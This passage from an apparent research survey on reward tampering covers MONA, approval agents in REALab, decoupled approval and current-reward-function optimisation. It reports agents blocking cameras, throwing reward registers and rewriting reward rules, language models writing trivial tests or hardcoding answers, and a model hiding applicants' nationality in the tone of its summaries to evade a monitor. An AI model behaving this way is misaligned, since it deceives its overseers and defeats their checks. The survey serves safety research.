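With ordinary reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives up the apple and walks to the register, because the discounted reward from the register is $0.99^4 \times 10/(1-0.99)$, or about 961. With ordinary reward and a discount factor of zero, the agent has no reason to go to either the register or the apple. Approval without myopia also fails, because the agent still adds up the inflated readings. The agent goes to the apple only when approval is combined with myopia.

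The result changes if the agent is already standing next to the register. Pushing the block now adds 10 to the very next reading, so the push shows 10 and a useful step shows 1. In general, if each state $s'$ adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to the feedback, a myopic agent that learns from ratings of its own actions will maximise

$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb E[\,c_{s'} \mid s, a\,]$$

Uesato and colleagues prove that a large enough corruption can always outweigh the supervisor's opinion. If a shove moves the block one time in five, and the supervisor rates the best action one point above the shove, the agent will prefer the shove whenever moving the block adds more than 5 points. Myopia removes the agent's incentive to look for chances to tamper, but it will still have an incentive to tamper when a chance turns up.

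### Approval agents in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested this in the Unlock Door task. They trained one approval agent with Q-learning and another with policy gradients.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Non-embedded (true rewards, directly) | 6% | 14.8 |

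Both approval agents tampered far less than the standard agent, but clearly more than the 6 percent explained by accidental bumps. They tampered if and only if they came across a register during the task. In one recorded episode, the agent gathered apples until it came across a register, threw it so that the reading jumped, and went back to the task.

This may be why the policy gradient agent lost so little true return. A throw takes only a moment, and even a lasting shift in the readings doesn't change the ranking of later actions.

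No person could have rated the roughly 100 million steps of training, so Uesato and colleagues used the trained non-embedded agent as the supervisor. It rated each action by its estimate of the action's value, minus its average estimate for all actions. This makes the method's returns look better, because the approval agents learned from a supervisor that had already solved the task, while the standard agent had to solve it from reward alone. The supervisor had no special knowledge of registers, however, so the drop in tampering didn't come from it deliberately giving tampering lower ratings.

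A supervisor this skilled can also give bad advice. It rates each action as if an expert would take over afterwards, but the learner has to carry on. For example, it might approve a short cut along a narrow ledge that an expert could walk safely but a beginner would fall off. Uesato and colleagues say the rating should ideally reflect how the current agent will behave. But then the ratings would have to change throughout training, and people might find them unnatural to give.

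### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the approach further at Google DeepMind and tried it on language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where an ordinary agent adds up all its later rewards, a MONA agent uses a single number from the supervisor. In state $s_i$, it chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

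Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished, and $r^A$ is the approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The change to the training code is small. The agent acts for a whole episode as usual. The program then splits the episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the normal update on each step separately, so a reward at step ten cannot strengthen an action taken at step one.

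Farquhar and colleagues confirm this with the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from the present action to every later reward, so the agent may have an incentive to influence all of them. Under MONA, the agent chooses each action only for that action's own reward and approval. It may still gain by influencing the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that a useless action will turn out well.

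MONA therefore targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none sufficient alone. Going to a register and then pushing is one example. Flattering a user in a single reply takes only one step, so MONA does not prevent it.

### An agent that can block the camera

One of the three test environments, Camera Dropbox, lets the agent interfere with a sensor. It is a four-by-four grid with two movable boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner, based on a 2015 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the observed reward is 1 for every box, minus 0.01 per step. The agent can put both boxes in if it first blocks the camera with one of them. The ideal reward, which the agent never sees,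 is 1 for the first box and minus 1 for the second.

If the honest route took 8 steps and the tampering route 20, the honest agent's observed and deserved rewards would both be 0.92. The tampering agent would observe 1.80 but deserve −0.20. The camera only cuts off the chance to earn more reward and doesn't compute the reward itself. The reward comes from a faulty rule, and a working camera limits how much the agent can gain from it.

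Farquhar and colleagues first solved the grid exactly, with value iteration. This method calculates the best total reward over one step, then over two steps, and so on, so stopping it after a given number of steps produces an agent with that horizon. A horizon of one is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the full episode, is ordinary reinforcement learning. The approval came from a policy that was optimal for the ideal reward. With a horizon of one, the agent put a single box in the hole and did not block the camera. As the horizon grew, blocking the camera became more common.

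They then added random errors to the approval. The myopic agent failed at the task more often, and restoring good performance required a somewhat longer horizon. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without tampering at some horizons. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, although it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval.

In a variant with semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before tampering appeared. A designer who knew how many steps the shortest form of tampering takes could pick a horizon accordingly, but nobody knows that number in a real system, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess. A short horizon also doesn't strictly rule out long schemes. If the first half of a scheme happens to earn good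 ratings for other reasons, the agent only has to find the second half.

They also trained neural networks on the grid with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data released with the code. After ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it exploited the camera in 0.0 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

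The approval may have produced this result by steering the agent away from the camera so early that it never learned the effect of blocking it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. Most of the safe exploration methods would not help with such an agent, because it has already discovered what blocking the camera does.

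The difference between 0 percent here and 18 to 26 percent in REALab is probably due more to the rooms than to the algorithms. In Camera Dropbox, no box starts at the edge of the grid, so the camera's view is always clear at first and the agent has to block it before it can benefit. In REALab, the registers are already in the room. If an agent in Camera Dropbox found the camera already blocked and the second box next to the hole, it would still earn an immediate point by pushing that box in. REALab is the relevant case for a personal assistant, because the user whose ratings it learns from is present at every step.

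### Does it work with a realistic supervisor?

In Camera Dropbox, as in REALab, the approval came from a policy that had already solved the task. Heath replaced this perfect supervisor with two small classifiers trained on examples, one predicting whether a step was part of the intended behaviour and the other whether it was part of blocking the camera. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

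The best of these agents never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of cases. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper, so this result is weak evidence of safety. He trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. He also did not repeat the original neural network training at full length, so the 91.5 and 0.0 percent figures still come only from the original team's runs.

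The supervisor was less perfect in Test-driven Development, an environment where a language model helps build its own scorer. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A second copy of the model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but is not instructed to check whether they cover the problem. The first model then writes a program, and its reward is mostly the share of its own tests that the program passes.

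After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 comes back as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then submitted a program that returns its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that return a constant. The MONA model received the same rewards, but the program's score did not affect how it learned to write tests. It ended with a lower observed reward but did much better on hidden tests. This held across ten runs of each method.

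In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why myopic training would lead the model to prefer thorough tests if the rater cared only about correctness, since trivial tests can be just as correct. Lindner agreed that the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks this makes the rater more realistic, because a human supervisor would also find ten copies of one test odd, even without knowing what the model was trying to do. Ordinary training used the same rater and still went wrong, so the rater's preference can't be the whole explanation. But MONA only stops later rewards from reinforcing tampering, so the supervisor's judgement or the model's existing habits must still favour the honest action.

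### Why the supervisor must not look at the result

Letting the supervisor see how things turn out could improve the ratings, but it can also bring the problem back, as Farquhar and colleagues show in their third environment. A language model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicts the right decision every time and cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

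Ordinary training produced a model that scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone when the applicant was English, and to reject applicants whose summaries were gloomy. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect it.

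In the next version of the experiment, approval of a summary depended on whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. Training was still myopic, but the approval now rewarded each summary for its effect on the later decision, so the model went back to hiding nationality in the tone, which the frozen copy responded to.

The supervisor therefore has to forecast consequences without observing them. Farquhar and colleagues order the ways of doing this from most to least cautious. The most cautious supervisor asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A less restrictive one asks whether the action looks useful given that the agent will continue the task, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. The least cautious plays out the whole episode and rewards each step by the final score, which is ordinary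 reinforcement learning. Getting the forecast from better forecasters is risky, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the supervisor to approve the trick the monitor was meant to catch.

A reply to *MONA*, a forum post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, suggests a small exception for agents that use a computer. The supervisor could see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many silly mistakes. That seems reasonable when the mistake is clicking the wrong link on a restaurant's website. But if the agent's action can alter what the supervisor sees, the exception again gives the agent an immediate way to raise its own rating.

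### What the supervisor can't foresee

The method limits the agent to learning what looks sensible to the supervisor beforehand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because a human supervisor would have rated it badly. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose tampering they thought people could still detect and correct.

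Approval doesn't limit the agent to the supervisor's skill, because recognising a good plan is usually easier than thinking of one. The agent can also explain its plan before the supervisor rates it, though this gives it more room to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would obtain from the next state, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the value under the best possible policy, the agent does as well as that policy. Both results measure performance by observed reward. In Camera Dropbox, the best policy for observed reward blocks the camera, so the supervisor has to forecast success at the intended task, since perfectly forecasting observed reward would teach the agent to tamper.

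Filan raised a deeper objection with Lindner, which Richard Ngo had made in 2020. The supervisor rates the future they imagine an action will lead to, so the agent gains by choosing actions whose imagined future looks better than the real one. For example, a supervisor who approves the first paragraph of a book because it promises a bestseller may be approving the start of propaganda. Lindner replies that such a scheme would have to look at least as good as honest work at every step, and that preparations for tampering usually look strange. This is plausible for pushing a box in front of a camera, but less reassuring for a system that understands its supervisor well. Lindner accepts that a superhuman system might find ways to make a bad strategy look good.

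The size of a step matters as much as the supervisor's foresight. In Test-driven Development, a model can use a single step to write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Some models did this until a penalty on long programs outweighed the reward for doing so. Lindner argues that single-step tricks are easier to catch because the agent has fewer ways to deceive within one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than a supervisor can judge accurately.

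People can't sensibly rate every movement of a robot's motors, but they can rate an instruction such as "go to the kitchen", and Uesato and colleagues expect real approval systems to use high-level actions like this. But if the robot knocks its reward sensor out of place on the way and this inflates the rating, the trip and the tampering are part of the same action, so the rating reinforces the tampering even with a discount factor of zero.

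## Separating the action taken from the action judged

The robot that knocks its sensor on the way to the kitchen repeats the trip because the inflated rating was for that trip. If the rating had been for another action, the robot would have had no reason to go that way again. Decoupling applies this idea by having an agent learn from feedback about an action other than the one it is taking, or a state other than the one it is in. Everitt and colleagues developed it in their 2017 paper on corrupt rewards as a way for an agent to check the rewards it receives. Uesato and colleagues later used it to remove the incentive to tamper that remains under approval.

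### Checking one room from another

In the 2017 decoupled model, an agent in state $s$ observes a randomly chosen state $s'$ and the reward $\hat R_s(s')$ that $s'$ appears to have from $s$. This reward is blank if $s$ provides no information about $s'$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward is blank unless $s'$ is the agent's own state.

Suppose there are two rooms, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there.

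| Agent | Observes in room A | Observes in room B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is 0 | B is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | (0, 1) |

The ordinary learner can't tell whether one of the rooms gives a false report of its own reward. The decoupled agent has received the same report in both rooms, so the report can be wrong only if both rooms are faulty. If the two reports had differed, the agent would have needed one from a third room to tell which was right.

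If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided that it can observe each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ observations, the correct ones are in the majority and all agree. The CR agent maximises expected true reward but could still fail badly in the five rooms with at most two faults. But if it could observe all five rooms from each of them, at least three of the five reports about any room would be correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that the CR agent's regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

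The theorem requires that the fault depend on the agent's location and that most locations be free of faults. A robot with a damaged sensor carries the fault from room to room, so most of its observations would be wrong. An agent in REALab that has displaced a register's base block has the same problem. The proof also assumes that the agent explores at random until it has made every possible observation, which is unsuitable for a robot that could break something while exploring.

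### Which kinds of feedback allow a check

Everitt and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with three other methods by the number of states from which an agent could learn about any given state.

| Method | Source of information | What the agent can learn about | Can it overcome sensor faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rewards | its current state | only if there are none |
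| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | the actions of a person who knows the true reward | states a few steps away | often not |
| Learning values from stories | news, novels, films | any state a story can describe | yes, under fairly realistic assumptions |
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | occasional careful human evaluations | any state the person evaluates | yes, if some evaluations take place in a safe state |

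With semi-supervised learning, the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is good. An agent that learns from stories might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness, but the stories it hears elsewhere would contradict them.

Some researchers argued that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its evidence, because it uses what it sees only to work out what the person wants. Everitt and colleagues answered with a counterexample. A robot and a person can be in either of two rooms, and the robot can go to either one or let the person influence where they end up. In room 2, the robot always sees the person choose room 2, yet half the time they end up in room 1. The person may prefer room 2 but manage to stay there only half the time. Or the person may prefer room 1 and reach it half the time, while a fault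 in room 2 makes the robot misread the choice.

Both explanations predict the same observations. In room 1, the person's actions have no effect, so the robot can't learn the person's preference from them. A robot that considers faults unlikely will conclude that the person prefers room 2 and stay there permanently. If the other explanation is true, it has the maximum regret. Everitt and colleagues note that this example is much more contrived than the shower example, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary learners. They expect agents that combine several sources of evidence to be safest, and point out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

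### Drawing a separate query

Feedback about random states takes a lot of effort to collect if the agent will never visit most of them. Uesato and colleagues therefore kept the agent's current state and decoupled only the action, following Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. They explain their method by starting from a simpler one, in which the agent describes each action and a person rates the description before the agent acts. An action that tampers with the channel can't affect its own rating, because the person has already given it. This simpler method would be impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

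Decoupled approval removes the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, which is the query. The two may happen to be the same, just as two rolls of a die may be. The version for policy gradients goes like this:

1. Start with policy parameters $\theta_0 = 0$.
2. Observe the current state $s$.
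3. Draw an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$, and separately draw a query $k$ from the same distribution.
4. Carry out $a$, which moves the world to a new state $s'$. The supervisor rates $k$, and the agent receives the possibly corrupted rating $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
5. Change the parameters by $\alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

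A high rating in the last step makes the query more likely in future, while the action the agent took gets no credit or blame. If the agent always set $k = a$ in step 3, this would be the ordinary policy gradient method with approval as feedback. An engineer can therefore add decoupling to an existing program by changing a few lines.

Kumar and colleagues say decoupled approval is closely related to the Counterfactual Oracle, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's design for question-answering systems. Developers train such a system only on answers that no one has read, so it has nothing to gain by influencing readers.

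### Why the tampering term disappears

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. The amount may depend on the state that the agent's action leads to, but not on which query the supervisor is rating:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

The expected change to the parameters, leaving out the learning rate, is then

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

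The second term splits into a product because $c_{s'}$ depends on the action and the gradient depends on the query, and the agent drew these independently. The last factor is always zero:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

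The probabilities of all queries must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. A bonus that goes to every query equally therefore cancels out on average, leaving the update the agent would have made if nobody could tamper with its ratings.

In the coupled version, where $k = a$, the corruption and the gradient depend on the same action, so the product does not split, and the action that causes the corruption also gets the credit for it.

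The result holds however large $c_{s'}$ is. Unlike several safe exploration methods, decoupled approval doesn't need anyone to recognise tampering, but it also doesn't discourage tampering. If the supervisor rates an action that happens to knock over a register as highly as one that doesn't, the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other.

### An example with two actions

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a world with just two actions. The good action deserves an approval of 1. The tampering action deserves 0, but it adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives on that step. With coupled feedback, the agent observes 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

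Let $p$ be the current probability of tampering. With decoupled feedback, four things can happen:

| Action taken | Action rated | Probability | True approval | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | $(1-p)^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| tampering | good | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 11 |
| good | tampering | $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0 |
| tampering | tampering | $p^2$ | 0 | 10 |

A query about the good action returns $1 + 10p$ on average, and a query about tampering returns $10p$. The average for the good action is therefore higher by exactly 1, whatever the value of $p$.

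If a single parameter controls the choice between the two actions, the average update under coupled feedback pushes it towards tampering in proportion to $9p(1-p)$. Under decoupled feedback, the average update pushes it away from tampering, but only a ninth as strongly, in proportion to $p(1-p)$. Single updates can still go the wrong way. When the agent tampers while asking for feedback on tampering, it observes 10 and becomes more likely to tamper. Only the equally inflated ratings of the good action offset this, so the agent needs enough data for the two to balance.

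Uesato and colleagues ran each policy gradient agent 100 times in this world from different starting points. The decoupled agent chose the good action more than 80 percent of the time in 95 runs, and the coupled agent did so in none. From the worst starting points, the decoupled agent explored too little to learn.

They also generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruptions larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80 percent of its supervisor's true return. The decoupled agent succeeded in all 1,000 worlds, and the coupled agent in 35 percent of them. These worlds satisfy the assumption behind the proof, so the experiment confirms that the mathematics works in practice, but it can't show how often real tampering takes this form.

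### How a changing policy can restore the incentive

Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that decoupling can fail with Q-learning. In the two-action world, a decoupled Q-learner often ended up tampering, even though queries about the good action had the higher expected rating at every step.

Suppose the agent's estimates currently favour tampering, and that its action and its query each follow the higher estimate 95 percent of the time. Queries about the good action return 10.5 on average, and queries about tampering return 9.5. But the agent asks about the good action only 5 percent of the time, so its estimate for that action rises slowly.

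When the estimate for the good action overtakes the estimate for tampering, the agent switches to the good action, taking it on 95 percent of steps and asking about it just as often. Because the agent now tampers so little, these queries return only 1.5 on average, and the estimate for the good action drops fast. The estimate for tampering should fall even lower, to 0.5, but the agent rarely asks about tampering, so that estimate stays close to its old high value and the agent soon favours tampering again.

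Statisticians call this confounding. The action and the query are independent while the policy is fixed, but both depend on the policy, which changes during training. Most queries about tampering come from periods when the agent is tampering a lot, so they tend to return high ratings even though asking about tampering does not affect the channel.

The remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which gives more weight to rare queries. The algorithm divides the learning rate by the probability of the query, so in this example an update about the less favoured action is 19 times as large as one about the favourite. On average, both estimates then move towards their targets at the same rate, and the good action keeps its lead after a switch. The agent also asks about every action with at least some minimum probability, which stops the weights from becoming enormous. With this correction, Uesato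 and colleagues prove that the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval:

$$Q_t(s,k) - Q_t(s,k') \;\to\; \delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')$$

They again ran each version 100 times, with random initial estimates:

| Q-learning agent | Runs in which it favoured the good action over 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| Decoupled, with the correction | 98% |
| Decoupled, without the correction | 15% |
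| Coupled approval | 0% |

Without the correction, what the agent learns depends on its initial estimates. If they make tampering unlikely, the agent often still learns the good action, because it rarely tampers while asking about tampering. A coupled agent doesn't have this protection, because tampering once by accident is enough to reward tampering.

The failure also shows that a one-step causal diagram can miss an incentive to tamper. In such a diagram, no path leads from the query to the corruption, so the query seems to offer no way to gain from tampering. The incentive appears only over many steps, as the learning algorithm updates the policy that produces both the query and the action taken. The corrected and uncorrected agents received feedback from the same function but learned opposite behaviour, so a designer can't tell from the feedback function alone what an agent will learn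 to pursue.

### Results in Unlock Door

The proofs cover agents that store a separate number for each state and action, or that follow the average update exactly. Uesato and colleagues used the Unlock Door task in REALab to test whether decoupling also helps large neural networks. The supervisor was the same network that had rated the coupled approval agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
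|---|---|---|
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Non-embedded (true rewards, directly) | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of accidental bumps. The agent walked past registers that a coupled agent would have picked up and thrown. The true return changed by only 0.3, well within the variation between runs. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering and improved the true return, but tampering stayed at twice the accidental rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction works less well when a neural network makes the estimates, since changing one estimate also changes others, though they don't rule out other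 causes.

Results on the second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, depended more on the supervisor than on decoupling. Every approval agent tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, whether decoupled or not. Uesato and colleagues trained the supervisor with a penalty for tampering. Without that penalty, the supervisor itself tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from its ratings. Decoupling stops an agent from gaining by tampering, but an agent that follows its supervisor's preferences will also learn the supervisor's carelessness about tampering.

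### When tampering favours its own rating

Uesato and colleagues think that the assumption of equal corruption is too strong for many real settings, and they don't expect it to hold exactly even in REALab. The two-action world shows how much depends on it. Here are the average ratings when tampering has different effects:

| Effect of tampering | Query about the good action | Query about tampering | Good action leads if |
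|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any rating | $1 + 10p$ | $10p$ | always |
| Replaces any rating with 10 | $1 + 9p$ | $10p$ | $p < 1$ |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | $1$ | $10p$ | $p < 0.1$ |

In the middle row, a rating form that always returns the top mark violates the assumption, but the good action still leads because every untampered rating favours it. Its lead shrinks as the agent tampers more often, and an agent that always tampers learns nothing.

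The last row describes a self-aggrandising action, which raises only its own observed rating. For example, a personal assistant might show its user a video arguing that the user should watch more such videos. Decoupling still protects an agent that seldom takes such an action, because the agent will seldom take the action and ask about it on the same step. If the agent takes it more than one time in ten, each inflated rating makes the action more likely, which leads to more inflated ratings. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee for agents that rarely take self-aggrandising actions could replace their strict assumption, but they leave the proof for later.

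Even a rare action that raises its own ratings can defeat decoupling if its effect lasts. A user won over by the video will still rate similar videos highly tomorrow, whatever the assistant is doing when it asks. In the two-action world, queries about tampering would then return 10 at every later step, and queries about the good action would return 1. Lasting damage to a register is harmless by comparison, because it shifts all ratings equally. Decoupling is therefore well suited to tampering that displaces a block, but much less so to tampering that changes a user's mind.

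A different assumption limits the number of corrupted ratings but not their form. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) models an outside adversary who sees each honest yes-or-no label and may flip it, up to a fixed total number of flips. The learner gets only one label for each sequence of behaviour it carries out, so it can't expose a false label by asking again. The adversary can flip the labels where doing so causes the most harm, which the assumption of equal corruption rules out. But the limit suits an outside attacker better than an agent that corrupts its own feedback, because a displaced base block can falsify every later rating.

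Rating an action before the agent carries it out also deals with part of the problem, because the action cannot then inflate its own rating. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses this timing in a method for making agents accept changes to their goals. The agent receives its whole reward after it chooses an action but before it acts, and it ignores all later rewards. Hudson proves that even an agent that has come to value the reward itself then gains nothing by altering how the reward is computed.

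In this method, the reward is the action's predicted value under the original goal. In practice, part of the agent's own network makes the prediction, so a person isn't needed at every step, but if the network learned from tampered rewards, its predictions would presumably reflect the tampering. Hudson's experiments measure whether agents accept shutdown and changes to their goals, so they don't test whether the method protects against tampering. Getting the rating before the action also doesn't prevent lasting effects from distorting it, because a user whom the agent has already won over gives inflated ratings then too.

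### What the supervisor has to supply

The proofs assume that the supervisor's true ratings are accurate, but decoupling makes accuracy harder to achieve. A supervisor giving coupled feedback can watch what the agent does, whereas one giving decoupled feedback has to imagine the consequences of an action the agent may never take.

An obvious way to automate the supervisor is to replace its imagination with a simulation, rating an action by how well a frozen copy of the agent finishes the task from there. Farquhar and colleagues call this idea conceptually related to decoupled approval, but when they used it in their loan experiment, the hidden signals returned. Their result rules out this way of automating the supervisor. It doesn't refute decoupled approval, because Uesato and colleagues' supervisor judges a query without simulating what follows.

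Farquhar and colleagues also say that decoupled approval makes stronger assumptions than MONA, which is fair because MONA needs no assumption about how tampering changes ratings. But MONA doesn't prevent single-step tampering, which decoupling is meant to address. Designers could use both. Uesato and colleagues see a particular need for decoupling when agents choose among high-level actions, such as the trip to the kitchen.

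The number of ratings needed is a more immediate obstacle. A person rating one query per second without a break would need more than three years to train a single REALab agent. Uesato and colleagues point out that other approval-based learners had mastered Atari bowling and simple Minecraft levels with less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But those learners used coupled feedback, and decoupling adds noise whenever the agent tampers, so it isn't clear that a decoupled agent could learn as quickly.

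Uesato and colleagues also leave open whether an agent could have an incentive to tamper in situations unlike its training, even if well-designed checks prevented tampering throughout training. Their proofs treat each state separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns in one state to others. They suggest attempting a proof for simpler learners that also generalise, such as linear models, before attempting one for neural networks.

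## Judging plans by the present reward function

Approval and decoupling rely on a supervisor who rates actions throughout training. A designer can also keep an ordinary reward function and change only how the agent uses it. A standard agent predicts how much reward a plan will bring. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts what the plan will do to the world, then scores the result with the reward function it has now. Rewriting the function doesn't raise a plan's score, because the agent doesn't use the rewritten version to score it.

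Let $k$ be the present step, $S_t$ the state that the agent predicts for a later step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that step. In the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the change comes down to one index:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{present function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

### Rocks and diamonds

Suppose their grid, which rewards diamonds in the goal area and penalises rocks, holds one diamond and three rocks, and the agent can reach a switch that makes each rock count as plus one instead of minus one. These are the rewards per step once the agent has carried out each plan:

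| Plan | Goal area afterwards | Score by the function then in force | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the switch and bring in everything | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | 4 | −2 |

The standard agent flips the switch because 4 is more than 1. An agent that uses its present function compares 1 with −2 and leaves the switch alone. It plans like this:

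1. It reads the reward function now in force.
2. It predicts the states that each possible plan would lead to.
3. It scores all those states with the function it has just read.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever function is in force at the next step.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this approach in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where words in the world set some of the rules. The agent could push a word to make rocks give reward instead of diamonds, and there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to do this. It collected more observed reward than the agent that judged plans by its present reward function, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

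That experiment used a simplified version of the method. The agent learned one value estimate for rocks and another for diamonds, and followed the one that the words currently named. If it pushed a word by accident, it could switch to collecting rocks. The researchers had also told it how to read the words, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could find its own reward function in the world and interpret it.

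### Where the idea came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, when he designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any of its own code, including its reward function. It makes a change only after proving that the change is beneficial by its current objective. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described agents he called observation-utility maximisers, which apply a utility function to the observations they expect instead of predicting a reward. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant remark that a reinforcement learner works against every measure to stop it from wireheading, but that the problem disappears if the designer switches to an observation-utility maximiser.

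Judging plans by the present reward function discourages an agent from rewriting the function, but not from falsifying its inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also applied a fixed test to its observations, and it used the delusion box to pass it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would change its own goals if it could do so at any moment. They compared three agents:

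| Agent | Function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change would affect its later actions? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | makes no difference | seeks changes |
| Ignorant | its present one | no | is indifferent to changes |
| Realistic | its present one | yes | avoids harmful changes |

One example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent submits the command because this gives it the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent does not, because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, which its present utility function rates as worse than continuing to play to win.

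Everitt and colleagues proved that the realistic agent switches only to policies whose actions are at least as good as those of its starting policy, judged by its original utility function, because switching to a worse policy would lower its expected score by that function. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function. They note that the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

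### Agents that plan for a change and agents that ignore it

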